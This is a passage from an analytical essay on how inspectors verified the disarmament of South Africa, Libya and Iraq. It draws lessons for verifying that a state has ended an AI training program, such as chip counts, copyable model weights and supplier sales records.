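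The size of South Africa's HEU stock suggested a weapons program. ISIS's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) puts the stock in 1991 at over 800 kilograms, with an average enrichment of about 70 percent. The country's research reactor also used HEU as fuel, but Cochran estimates that at its reduced power it needed only about 3.6 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, so the stock would have lasted some 150 years. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, recalls in PNNL's collection that he was relieved when De Klerk confessed, because otherwise the IAEA would have had to announce the program itself.

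The inspectors had suspicions, but the member states had asked the agency only to verify "the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations and material". Nobody had asked it to establish whether South Africa had ever built a bomb, whether it still had the parts, or how quickly it could start again. The 1992 report has held up well on the material, but it was almost no evidence about the rest, since an inspector could have found every gram of uranium in its declared place while the bombs, emptied of their uranium, sat a few kilometers away. A coalition that asked a state closing its training program only for a list of its current chips would get an equally narrow answer.

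### Checking bombs that no longer existed

On March 17, 1993, De Klerk ordered the destruction of the weapons program's documents. Officials finished on March 23, and De Klerk spoke to parliament the next day. By the time the main IAEA team arrived in April, South Africa had dismantled the weapons and destroyed most of the drawings. The team had to check that South Africa had built the number of bombs it claimed and that nothing usable remained.

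The uranium was again the easiest part to verify. Armscor had recorded the HEU components as it dismantled them, and the AEC had kept its own records of the HEU returned to it, so the inspectors could compare the two. South Africa had also appointed an outside auditor, the physicist Wynand Mouton, to watch the removal and return of the HEU. Kelley thinks this was done well.

For the other parts, the team relied on the records and components Armscor had kept. Each finished weapon had a "build-history" logbook that recorded how workers had made it, and brief handwritten lists recorded the components they later took apart. The inspectors compared the logbooks with these lists, then checked the identification numbers on surviving parts against both. Perricos remembers spending about four days in a vault surrounded by paper. Most of it was in Afrikaans, which Perricos couldn't read, so a Norwegian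 colleague who had learned some Dutch in Belgium helped.

The team also interviewed senior staff and visited the workshops, vaults and explosives test sites. The IAEA does not normally employ people who know bomb design, and Kelley was the only staff member with the necessary clearance, so Kelley conducted the interviews that touched on bomb design. Kelley then gave the director general a summary of the findings without the design details. The rest of the team therefore had to take Kelley's word for part of the result.

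This evidence was incomplete. Armscor had kept no dismantling records for the first bomb or for the experimental devices. Neither Armscor nor the AEC had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the program, because they treated it as ordinary metal. That gap was less serious than it sounds, since such uranium can't fuel a gun-type bomb. Kelley describes the destruction of the non-nuclear parts as haphazard. Workers had cut up the gun barrels but had put some other components in storage. The IAEA asked for further destruction and set a standard that took into account whether restoring a destroyed item would be harder than building a new one.

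IAEA inspectors could watch only one part of the dismantling, the sealing of the test shafts at Vastrap. In July 1993 they watched workers fill both shafts with sand and reinforced concrete plugs. They checked other claims about dismantling by comparing records, physical remnants and testimony, and the claims were convincing mainly because these sources agreed in so many small details.

Nobody could repeat that comparison today. The IAEA recommended that South Africa keep the remaining archive for three months and then destroy it, because the papers that proved the dismantlement would also have helped somebody build new bombs. Perricos recalls trucks carrying them into the desert to be burned. The agency withheld its own detailed files from member states and later lost them. According to Kelley, some turned up in 2008, and a clerk destroyed them the following year. Only the published conclusions,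 a few technical accounts and the inspectors' memories survive.

### Access, with two exceptions

The IAEA had carried out 22 inspection missions by September 1993, with more than 150 inspections at individual sites. Most of the effort went into the uranium. Kelley (2023) estimates in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament: Lessons Learned in South Africa, Iraq and Libya* that inspectors spent about 30 person-days in the field investigating the weapons themselves, compared with hundreds on the nuclear material.

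South Africa gave the agency a standing invitation to visit any place connected with the former weapons program and said it would consider requests to see other places case by case. Perricos remembers the offer as "anytime, anyplace", and the difference hardly mattered in practice because South Africa granted every request. It also helped the inspectors reach Vastrap, although the air force had the wrong coordinates and couldn't find it at first.

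Both sides agreed in advance on two exceptions. The inspectors could not investigate the foreign suppliers of materials, equipment and knowledge, because South Africa had broken international sanctions and the answers might have led to prosecutions. They also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the bombs, since this might have revealed conventional military secrets. Kelley thinks neither restriction prevented the team from reaching a conclusion, and says South Africans occasionally ignored the restrictions in private conversation.

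The limit on missiles did little harm, because American specialists destroyed many of the country's missile facilities under a separate arrangement. The limit on suppliers did more harm. South Africa had imported some of the natural uranium it fed into the pilot plant, and the AEC had already withheld the shipping documents from the inspectors in 1992. The inspectors therefore had to accept South Africa's figures for part of the feed, one of the main quantities in the uranium balance, without seeing the suppliers' papers.

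It also left the program's business contacts unexamined. Kelley reports that in 1993 the Circle was making magnets of a size and strength suitable for enrichment centrifuges, and that this may have benefited the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. The network later supplied Libya. The IAEA could be right that South Africa had no bombs left and still miss the spread of its skills to other countries.

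### Seventeen more years

Kelley judges that the fate of the weapons and the uranium was clear within about six months of the disclosure, but the formal process took far longer. Inspectors kept visiting the factories that had received machine tools and presses from the weapons program, to check that the equipment was being used for peaceful work. South Africa gave the IAEA wider inspection rights in 2002. In 2004 a special mission returned to the key sites, examined equipment and interviewed staff again. It found no sign that the program had been revived, and the special oversight then ended.

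In 2010 the IAEA drew its "broader conclusion" about South Africa for the first time, the strongest finding it regularly makes about a country. The finding is that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. The agency bases it on inspectors having found no sign that the state has diverted declared nuclear material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. It reviews such conclusions every year.

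South Africa was believed even though some questions remained open. Measuring the HEU in some of the waste took until 2012. The waste included thousands of drums on a hill that inspectors said was full of cobras and pythons. Kelley regards this as an accounting problem that gave no reason to fear a new weapons program. South Africa also kept hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium, under inspection, and used it to make medical isotopes. It therefore still held the bomb ingredient that takes longest to make, but other governments accepted this because they trusted the country.

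### Records or politics?

South Africa was believed partly because its politics had changed. A ceasefire in Angola had removed much of the military threat, apartheid was ending, and sanctions gave the government a strong reason to seek acceptance abroad. Kelley argues that the bombs had never had much military use, and that the armed forces probably saw them as a liability. The government also expected to lose power soon, which gave it reason to leave a clear record, because its successors might discover anything it hid.

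All this made cheating less likely from the start. In the earlier example, a clean inspection lowered the suspicion of cheating from 30 percent to about 8 percent. If the political change had first lowered it to 10 percent, the same inspection would have lowered it further, to about 2 percent.

But the political change alone was not enough to make South Africa's claim credible. De Klerk's government kept the program secret for more than three years after deciding to end it, and for a year and a half after accepting inspections. In 1992, with the reforms well under way, the CIA still doubted the uranium declaration, and State Department analysts thought the evidence was too ambiguous to tell whether South Africa was cheating. Foreign intelligence could not easily settle the matter because American agencies had failed to penetrate the program's secrecy, according to the National Security Archive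 (2006), which publishes declassified documents.

The old operating records did more than the change of government to answer the inspectors' specific doubts. Inspectors could use them to narrow the gap in the uranium accounts without having to trust the new government. Politics mattered most in getting inspectors access to the records and to the people who could explain them. Without the records, even a sincere reformed government would have been in a much weaker position.

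South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programs of the 1970s and 1980s offer a partial comparison. Heinonen (2016), in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons programs*, notes that only the end of the nuclear program was internationally verified. The same political change applied to all three programs, but no international inspectors compared the old chemical and biological production records with what was left.

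## What did Libya's surrender of its nuclear program prove?

South Africa took its weapons apart in private and later proved it with old records. Libya showed inspectors few records, but it let the United States and Britain carry its nuclear equipment out of the country. The removal was very good evidence about the equipment that left, but weaker evidence that nothing else remained. Some of Libya's chemical weapons did remain.

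### From secret talks to Tennessee

According to *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004), Libya's intelligence chief approached British officials in March 2003 and offered to end the country's weapons programs in return for normal relations. Nine months of secret talks followed, but by September they were going slowly. In October, Western governments diverted a German-owned ship bound for Libya to an Italian port. Five containers labeled "used machine parts" held thousands of components for gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. The components came from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which had them made in Malaysia.

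American officials showed the Libyans photographs of the parts, and less than two weeks later Libya let in a team of American and British specialists. A second team came in December, and the Libyans surprised it with drawings of a nuclear bomb. On December 19, 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles.

Libya's motives are still disputed. American officials credited the invasion of Iraq, but Salama's *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?* cites a former official who recalled that Libya made a similar offer in 1999, when it badly wanted relief from sanctions.

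The removal began within weeks. *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (Tobey, 2014) describes how crews in Tripoli spent almost five hours on the night of January 25, 2004, loading 17 pallets onto an American military plane. The cargo weighed about 55,000 pounds and included centrifuge rotors, missile guidance sets, documents, and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. The plane landed in Tennessee the next day, and the equipment went into storage at Oak Ridge. In March a ship took away another 1,000 tons, including more centrifuge parts, 38 tons of special steel, and components of a plant for making uranium hexafluoride.

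### Why removal was convincing

Because Libya's centrifuges were moved to Tennessee, nobody had to visit Libya to check that they were switched off. Removal also lengthened the time Libya would have needed to restart, since it would have had to buy everything again after its supplier had been exposed. Other governments had trusted South Africa to keep its weapons-usable uranium, but Kelley points out that Libya was not allowed to keep even one storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride.

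The equipment flown out of Libya could not by itself show that nothing was left behind. To judge that, the United States and Britain relied on their intelligence services, which had a good view of Libya's dealings with its supplier, the Khan network, and could compare what Libya handed over with what it had bought.

Other methods had done badly. Libya had signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1980, but routine inspections had not uncovered the centrifuge program. In early 2003 somebody asked Kelley to study satellite pictures of Tajoura, Libya's known nuclear research center, because "something was up" there, but the centrifuge work was at other sites that nobody had yet discovered. The IAEA had also missed the factory in Malaysia, which handled ordinary metal and no nuclear material. In an AI case, the equivalent of the Khan network's order book would be the chip companies' sales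 records, which should be much easier to get.

Such a comparison only works if both sides count the same thing. When American officials displayed the Libyan equipment at Oak Ridge in March 2004, they spoke of more than 4,000 centrifuges. David Albright, a former inspector, objected that these were only the outer casings, and doubted that more than two had rotors, the spinning parts, which are far harder to make. Counting casings therefore greatly exaggerated what Libya had given up. More worryingly, it could keep people from asking whether anybody had made the missing rotors and, if so, where they were. Inspectors would likewise need to ask where the AI chips were if they received a shipment of servers with the chips removed.

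Salama's inventory shows that Libya was far from a bomb. Libya had one complete set of nine centrifuges of an older type, two larger sets in various stages of assembly, and parts for 128 more machines, 220 in all. By Salama's estimate, enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 750 centrifuges running for a year and six tons of uranium hexafluoride. At that rate, all 220 machines would have needed more than three years, and the nine finished ones more than eighty. Libya also had less than a third of the uranium hexafluoride it needed.

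The bomb drawings, by contrast, persuaded people because Libya could have kept them secret at little risk, since Western intelligence services had not known they existed. Suppose that 80 percent of honest states would volunteer such a secret, but only 20 percent of cheating ones would. An observer who had thought Libya equally likely to be honest or cheating should then have lowered their estimate of the chance of cheating to 20 percent.

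Bomb drawings can be copied, and Kelley writes that it is impossible to say whether Libya handed over its only set. The surrender was therefore good evidence that Libya was candid in December 2003, but poor evidence that it no longer had a bomb design. Model weights pose the same problem, because a state can hand over a drive containing them and keep a copy.

Deciding what to do with the drawings was also difficult. The IAEA's director general at first wanted them destroyed in Libya, then accepted that they were important legal evidence. The agency had no secure place to keep them, so they went to the United States and Britain, although they still formally belong to the IAEA.

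### Two inspectors and thirty days

The IAEA had plenty of staff who could account for Libya's nuclear material, but to find out whether Libya had started building a weapon, it sent two people, Kelley and a French weapons engineer. They spent their one day with the drawings listing what Libya would need to make the parts, such as particular machine tools and high explosives, and then looked for those things. They found no sign of a hidden effort, and Kelley reports that they judged Libya's claim to have done no actual weapons work to be "largely true".

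The two inspectors spent about 30 person-days in the field and visited some 20 facilities, including universities, missile factories and explosives plants. Everything Libya declared was within about 100 kilometers of Tripoli. The area of a circle with that radius is less than 2 percent of Libya's, even counting the half of the circle that lies in the Mediterranean. The inspectors did not consider rumors of North Koreans at al-Kufrah, in the far southeast, serious enough to be a high concern.

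The inspectors had little choice about where to look. Kelley says that no IAEA member state briefed them on the Libyan program, not even the governments that knew most about Libya's purchases. They chose sites together with the Libyan organization that had run the weapons program and traveled in government cars with government drivers, so surprise visits were practically impossible.

An inspection like this can confirm what a state has declared, but it often misses what the state has hidden. If it would miss nine hidden sites out of ten, and honest states always pass, a clean result lowers the estimated probability of a hidden site from 30 percent to only about 28 percent. Most of the confidence in Libya's nuclear disarmament had to come from evidence about the supply network and from Libya's behavior. Governments without access to the intelligence had to rely on the word of governments that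 had seen it.

The Libyans granted every request to visit a site, usually within a day, but refused requests for government orders and financial records. Kelley thinks they wanted to hide corruption that could have ruined senior officials. This is plausible, so the refusal was only weak evidence of cheating. It still made verification harder, because payment records are one of the few things that can reveal an undeclared purchase. An honest AI company might likewise resist an audit of its chip purchases to hide unpaid taxes or bribes.

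Rivalry inside the government partly made up for this. The managers of the missile program resented the money spent on the nuclear program, and relations were so bad that some nuclear officials left the room when the inspectors met the missile managers. The two groups had little reason to protect each other, and talking to both helped the inspectors work out that the programs were largely separate.

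The inspectors' training limited what they could recognize. When they visited what Kelley calls a biological weapon plant, they could tell that it wasn't a nuclear facility, but not what it was for.

### After the sanctions were lifted

The United States lifted its remaining sanctions in September 2004. Kelley writes that Libya quickly stopped cooperating once sanctions had gone and oil sales had resumed, because it had what it wanted. But in November Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, complained that the country had not been properly rewarded and that Iran and North Korea would therefore see little reason to follow its example.

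By then the IAEA had also stopped inspecting some of the most useful equipment left in the country, the vacuum induction furnaces in Libya's missile factories. These can melt uranium in the quantities a weapon needs, though inspectors found no sign that anyone had used them for this. The IAEA put the factories on a list of sites to keep inspecting, but removed them almost immediately because they did not process nuclear material. Kelley thinks the agency gave up its right to keep checking the furnaces and got nothing in return. Regaining access later would have been difficult.

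The furnaces alone could not have produced a bomb. Libya had no working enrichment plant, and Salama lists only 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about half of what the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. It was in fresh reactor fuel that went back to Russia. But the decision shows how a narrow definition can undo a sensible inspection. If an agreement on AI defined a relevant site as one that had trained a frontier model, inspectors would have to ignore an inference center with 50,000 chips suitable for training one.

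Outside observers were enthusiastic. Cirincione and Prasad wrote in December 2004 that American and IAEA officials had verified the disarmament as "transparent and almost complete". The nuclear part of that assessment has held up. By 2018 the IAEA had drawn its broader conclusion about Libya, as it had about South Africa. The 2011 revolution was a harder test than any inspection because it removed the people who would have kept a bomb program secret, and no hidden bomb program came to light.

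### The shells that Libya left out

The revolution did expose chemical weapons. Libya had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004, which required it to declare its whole arsenal to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and destroy it. According to Fox News' *Inspectors*, the declaration filled 14 file cartons, and inspectors finished checking it two weeks after receiving it. Libya declared nearly 25 tonnes of bulk mustard agent, several thousand empty aerial bombs and several production facilities, but no filled munitions, according to OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons* (2014).

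On November 1, 2011, days after Gaddafi's death, the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found more suspected chemical weapons (Mail & Guardian, *Libyan chemical weapons stockpile intact*, 2011). They submitted a formal declaration on November 28 and another in February 2012. In the first inspection, in January 2012, inspectors confirmed additional mustard agent in bulk and identified a separate group of munitions, mainly artillery shells, as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2012). An OPCW spokesman said at the time that the shells were empty, but the organization's later statements describe munitions loaded with mustard agent.

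| | Declared in 2004 | Added in 2011 and 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Mustard agent | 24.7 tonnes | About 1.6 tonnes |
| Filled munitions | None | Artillery shells, aerial bombs and bomb components |
| Unfilled munitions and related equipment | 3,563 items | 207 items |

Libya originally declared 24.7 tonnes, according to Arab News' *Libya marks destruction of last chemical arms*, and the later total was 26.3 tonnes, according to Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*. The difference is the 1.6 tonnes, which matches the amount of agent in filled munitions given in OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013). The 207 unfilled items appear in OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2011* (2012). Westcott's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014) reports that the last filled munitions Libya destroyed were 517 artillery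 projectiles, eight bombs and 45 plastic tubes of agent meant for bombs.

Gaddafi's government had left only about 6 percent of its mustard agent undeclared, but this included all the agent already in weapons. Published evidence doesn't settle whether the government hid the munitions or lost track of them. Forgetting hundreds of filled shells would be strange, though the stockpile was badly kept. Tobey describes mustard agent stored in plastic jugs, in warehouses secured only by padlocks.

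Several checks that might have caught the omission were too crude or were not used. American intelligence had expected about 100 tonnes of mustard agent, four times what Libya declared. An estimate so far from the declared figure could not have revealed that Libya had left out another 1.6 tonnes. The convention lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site in another member state, but OPCW notes that no member did so in 2011 or in previous years. OPCW inspectors kept checking the stocks that Libya had declared, which were all there.

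The shells may also have come from a source that intelligence on the Khan network did not cover. American officials suspected that Iran had supplied them, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections*. Detailed knowledge of one supplier's business is little help in working out what a state bought from another. Nvidia's complete sales records, for example, would not show how many AI chips a state had bought from a Chinese manufacturer.

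Libya's conduct in 2004 would have reassured most observers. It listed about 2,000 tonnes of ordinary industrial chemicals that it could probably have omitted without objection. Libyan officials had admitted to only 1,500 chemical bombs in October 2003, but they later produced 3,563, including several hundred from a garage belonging to the head of the weapons programs. They explained that they had not at first believed Gaddafi would go through with disarmament, and insisted that the new figure was complete.

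A state can volunteer secrets, admit to more than it has to and correct its own errors, and still submit an incomplete declaration. Libya's candor about its bomb drawings was reasonable evidence that it was being open about its nuclear program, but weaker evidence that it was being open about its artillery shells, which other officials may have controlled and which Gaddafi may have wanted to keep for other reasons. A coalition that divides a declaration into chips, weights and sites should also judge each part separately.

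### What other governments learned from Gaddafi's fall

In 2011 rebels with direct support from NATO overthrew Gaddafi and killed him. Ludovica Castelli, a historian writing for the Stimson Center, describes how Libya went from a disarmament "success story" to a warning against disarming. Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West in return for the equivalent of a child's candy. North Korea's state news agency wrote in 2016 that the governments of Iraq and Libya had fallen after giving up their nuclear programs. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam concluded that a country must stay strong and never trust NATO.

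Kelley replies that Libya had no nuclear weapons program to give up, only a cache of documents that it had no system for using. By "program" Kelley must mean work on the weapon itself, because Libya did have a program to enrich uranium. With that qualification, Kelley is right that Gaddafi did not trade away a deterrent in 2003. His government still had mustard shells in 2011, but they did not prevent his overthrow.

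This doesn't fully answer Khamenei, whose argument also concerns what Libya might have had by 2011 if it had continued its program. A Libyan bomb by then seems unlikely, though nobody can rule it out. Libya had money and would have had eight more years, but its supplier had been exposed, most of its centrifuges lacked the part that is hardest to make, and Castelli describes a program crippled by mismanagement and weak institutions.

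It is harder to tell whether Gaddafi's fall changed what other governments did. Castelli believes that his fall and later broken promises severely reduced the chance of voluntary disarmament. The evidence is mostly public statements by governments that already had reasons to keep their programs. North Korea first tested a nuclear device in 2006, five years before Gaddafi died. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work in 2015, four years after his death, despite Khamenei's speech. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018, which gave Iran a more direct reason for distrust than anything in Libya had.

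Even so, any government that considers closing an AI program will know that Gaddafi was later overthrown and killed. A state that fears the same fate has a motive to keep some capability in reserve. That would make the coalition more suspicious of honest states too, unless it could credibly protect states after they disarmed.

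## Why was Iraq not believed after its weapons were gone?

In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed almost all its hidden chemical and biological weapons and ended its nuclear program. It later changed its account of those weapons many times, but its main claim, that none were left, was largely true. Iraq could not prove this, and in March 2003 the United States led an invasion, which it justified by the danger of such weapons.

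Iraq had blown up much of the evidence in the desert, and its officials kept lying about some of what had happened, even when the truth might have helped them. By contrast, South Africa could show inspectors old operating logs, and Libya let other governments take its centrifuges away.

### How Iraq broke the rules in 1991

After a UN-approved coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear part, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. UNSCOM's *Letter Dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) describes a procedure with three steps:

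1. Iraq would disclose all its banned weapons, materials and facilities.
2. UNSCOM would verify what Iraq had disclosed.
3. Iraq would give up the banned items for destruction or removal under international supervision.

The order was important, because inspectors could then count each weapon before anyone destroyed it.

Iraq decided within weeks not to disclose everything. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in the *Biological Warfare* part of its 2004 report that the heads of the weapons programs drew up a list of options in April 1991, ranging from declaring everything to hiding everything. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran the weapons industry and chose partial disclosure. Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons but denied having any nuclear or biological weapons program. It declared 48 operational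 missiles and kept another 85. Most Iraqi officials expected the inspectors to stay for only a couple of months.

In late June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots over the heads of IAEA inspectors, who still photographed undeclared uranium enrichment equipment. The Iraqi leadership panicked. Mahmud Bilal, the scientist who directed the destruction of the chemical and biological munitions, recalled being ordered to get rid of all the hidden munitions within 48 hours. When he replied that this was impossible, his superior told him to use the air force and the missile force. That summer, workers blew up missiles and warheads, buried the pieces in the desert, melted down some equipment and poured germ agents onto the ground.

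Iraq told UNSCOM in March 1992 that it had destroyed weapons. In a letter to the Security Council on November 17, 1997, it wrote that it had carried out the destruction "entirely unrecorded" because it had not foreseen having to prove it to anybody (quoted in an UNSCOM account republished by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2008).

The letter was slightly exaggerated. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a survey by the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, mentions two inventory diaries from when Iraq said it had destroyed its missile fuel. UNSCOM asked for the diaries, but Iraq said it no longer had them. An officer at a firing range had also kept a diary of the bombs destroyed there. But scattered notes like these could not replace a count by inspectors.

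### Planted fragments and changing stories

Once Iraq had admitted the secret destruction, UNSCOM had to reconstruct it from fragments, photographs and interviews. Iraq tampered with the interviews and the fragments, planting pieces of destroyed weapons at some sites and moving or removing pieces at others. UNSCOM's aerial photographs exposed some of the false accounts. For example, Iraq claimed to have destroyed 15 special warheads at Nibai on July 9, 1991, and produced a document in support, but a photograph from that day showed no warheads and no destruction there.

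Iraq also said it had destroyed some missile launchers at Bismayah in July 1991. When pictures contradicted this as well, it changed the date to October. Until August 1997, it had coached the staff UNSCOM interviewed to repeat the July story. According to Iraq's later account, the launchers had been destroyed, so officials had spent six years defending a false date. UNSCOM found other Iraqi accounts to be correct. But because Iraq had planted some fragments, inspectors who dug up a piece of a warhead had to ask when it had been put there, which made genuine fragments weaker evidence.

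Iraq denied its biological weapons program completely until 1995. Its main factory, Al Hakam, had survived the war, and the staff disguised it as a civilian plant that made a biological pesticide and protein for animal feed. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told UNSCOM's chairman that Iraq would satisfy him about the biological program if his June 1995 report was positive about missiles and chemical weapons. The report was positive enough, and on July 1 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents on a large scale, but denied putting any into weapons.

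A few weeks later, in August, Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan. Iraq blamed him for the concealment, handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm, and revealed much more about its biological weapons. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years, and had to revise positive findings it had already reported to the Security Council.

Kamel's defection therefore damaged trust in the inspectors' methods as well as in Iraq. A government that initially saw a 30 percent chance that Iraq was hiding a weapons program would lower its estimate to about 8 percent after a clean inspection if inspectors missed a fifth of hidden programs, but only to about 20 percent if they missed three fifths.

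Iraq's later accounts also changed. It had declared five missile warheads filled with anthrax and 16 filled with botulinum toxin. The British Iraq Inquiry describes how a senior official then swapped the two numbers, contradicting three years of statements by the people who had filled and destroyed the warheads. UNSCOM's samples suggested that at least seven had held anthrax, so the original figure was probably wrong. Bilal later explained that nobody knew the right numbers because the filling had not been recorded. It would have been most accurate for Iraq to say it didn't know, but the UN required declarations to be "full, final and complete", and officials seem to have guessed the missing figures.

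Several times Iraq claimed that a document no longer existed, and then inspectors found it or Iraq produced it. In July 1998 an UNSCOM team found a paper on the use of chemical munitions in the 1980s. According to the paper, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, so up to 6,000 more could have been left in 1991. Iraqi officials took the paper from the chief inspector and did not give it back to UNSCOM.

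The next month Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, arguing that Iraq controlled the most basic information and had a duty to disclose it. That position was reasonable because Iraq had just confiscated evidence, but it left Iraq unable to clear itself of suspicion on any question where the records really were gone. Inspections stopped in December 1998 and resumed only on November 27, 2002.

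### Why inspectors could close most of the nuclear file

At first, Iraq was no more honest about its nuclear program than about its other programs. According to Kelley, a former deputy leader of the IAEA's team in Iraq, the first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and described only activities the IAEA already knew about. In September 1991 inspectors raided two office buildings before dawn. When the inspectors refused to give up the documents they had seized, Iraqi officials held them in a parking lot for several days. The team still got two progress reports on the bomb program out of the country, and these guided the inspections for years.

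Specialists from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands also helped the inspectors. They had followed Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge program, so they could look for the exact serial numbers of machines that suppliers had delivered. By the end of 1992 the inspectors had accounted for the highly enriched uranium, and most of the nuclear facilities no longer existed. Kelley estimates that the IAEA's team spent about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, a hundred times as many as weapons inspectors later spent in Libya. From 1994 to 1998 the team made about 1,500 more visits and interviews, and kept a database of machine tools across the country. Water samples from Iraq's rivers showed no sign of secret plutonium production.

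When the inspectors returned in 2002, they found that Iraq had restarted nothing significant. They searched the files of Iraqi trading companies, which contradicted Western intelligence claims that Iraq had a nuclear weapons program. UNMOVIC's chemical, biological and missile teams declined to take part in that search.

The nuclear inspectors made mistakes too. In 1991 they feared their mission might end within months, so they destroyed centrifuge rotors and other equipment before studying them properly. When they later asked what the equipment had been for, Iraqi officials replied that the inspectors ought to know what they had destroyed. Contaminated samples at the IAEA also led to false accusations against Iraq. Kelley adds that in the mid-1990s the inspectors and the Iraqi agency that dealt with them settled into a comfortable routine, since each owed its existence to the other.

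Some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul in 2014, two years after the IAEA had concluded that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material. The IAEA had missed them despite all the work behind its conclusion, though a few kilograms of uranium compounds are a long way from a bomb.

The nuclear file was easier to close largely because Iraq had not yet built a bomb. Inspectors had to account for uranium, machines and buildings, most of which they had seen or could trace through suppliers. In the other files they had to account for thousands of finished munitions and large quantities of chemicals and germs, much of which had disappeared in the summer of 1991.

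### About 100 open issues

On March 6, 2003, UNMOVIC completed a 173-page working document on what remained unresolved. It had grouped about 100 issues into 29 clusters, of which five concerned missiles, six munitions and other means of delivery, seven chemical weapons and 11 biological weapons. For each cluster, UNMOVIC listed what Iraq could do to help settle it.

The issues varied greatly in importance. One concerned a hallucinogen called BZ, which UNMOVIC thought had little military use. Others involved usable weapons. Iraq said that shortly after the Gulf War it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and that the agent would have decayed long ago. But UNSCOM had recovered a dozen such shells in 1997 and 1998, and their mustard was still 94 to 97 percent pure. Inspectors had also found no remains of about 50 missile warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed.

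Most of the clusters concerned weapons made before 1991. UNMOVIC reported that its inspections had so far detected no banned chemical or biological activity since 1998. It did find that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile had flown 183 kilometers in a test, 33 kilometers over the limit. Iraq began destroying these missiles under supervision on March 1.

### Ten thousand liters of anthrax

The anthrax cluster shows why more cooperation could not always close an issue. Iraq declared that it had produced 8,445 liters of liquid anthrax, almost all of it at Al Hakam in 1990. That plant's annual report for 1990, which UNSCOM considered credible, supported the figure for that year. But the inspectors had several other ways to estimate the total:

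| Basis of the estimate | Anthrax produced, in liters |
|---|---|
| Iraq's declaration | 8,445 |
| The declaration plus the extra amount UNMOVIC inferred | About 15,400 |
| UNSCOM's estimate from missing growth medium, the nutrients that bacteria feed on | 15,000 to 25,000 |
| UNSCOM's estimate from the capacity of Iraq's equipment | 22,000 to 39,000 |

The last two rows show how much Iraq could have made, which may be far more than it did make. UNMOVIC had what it called credible information that Iraq had held 7,000 liters more germ agent in January 1991 than it had declared, and inferred that this was probably all anthrax. Al Hakam and a vaccine plant together could have made about that much in the first two weeks of the month. This would have used about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, less than the 167 kilograms Iraq had reported lost or stolen. Inspectors had also found traces of anthrax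 in the vaccine plant's equipment, although Iraq denied ever making anthrax there.

By Iraq's account, about 3,400 liters of anthrax were left after workers had filled the bombs and warheads. The extra 7,000 liters would bring the total to about 10,400. UNMOVIC also had information that Iraq had moved its bulk agent away from Al Hakam during the war, including about 10,000 liters of anthrax, which is close to that total.

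Iraq said staff had destroyed all the remaining biological agent at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC doubted this because the staff were then removing traces of the program before inspectors came, and were unlikely to have brought the anthrax back to the site. It concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 liters of anthrax had not been destroyed and might still exist.

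The reasoning up to that conclusion was careful. But Iraq could have lied about where and when it destroyed the anthrax and still have destroyed it somewhere else. UNMOVIC had much more evidence that Iraq had lied than that any anthrax remained.

Measuring how much anthrax Iraq had dumped could not settle the matter either. UNSCOM had found live anthrax at the dump site, which confirmed that Iraq had dumped some there but not how much or when. In February 2003 Iraq proposed examining the site with advanced technology. Even a perfect measurement would have had no reliable total to be compared with, because estimates of Iraq's production ranged from about 8,000 to 39,000 liters. UNSCOM had already decided that it could not draw up a balance of biological agents produced and disposed of, because it had no firm basis for either figure.

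South Africa's uranium was easier to account for than Iraq's bacteria, because a few vials of bacteria can be grown into a new stock. In an AI program, chips are more like the uranium and model weights more like the bacteria.

The cluster on VX, a nerve agent, had a similar problem. Iraq offered to measure the 1.5 tonnes of VX that it said it had dumped. UNMOVIC replied that the real issue was whether Iraq had been able to make VX pure and stable enough to store. Measuring the amount in the soil could not answer that. Iraq had also not accounted for large quantities of the chemicals needed to make VX.

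### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group could go almost anywhere in the country after the invasion and could question the officials whom the coalition held prisoner, including Saddam. Its *Regime Strategic Intent* and other chapters give these findings:

| File | What inspectors reported by March 2003 | What the Iraq Survey Group found in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No revived program | The program ended in 1991, and Iraq's ability to rebuild it decayed |
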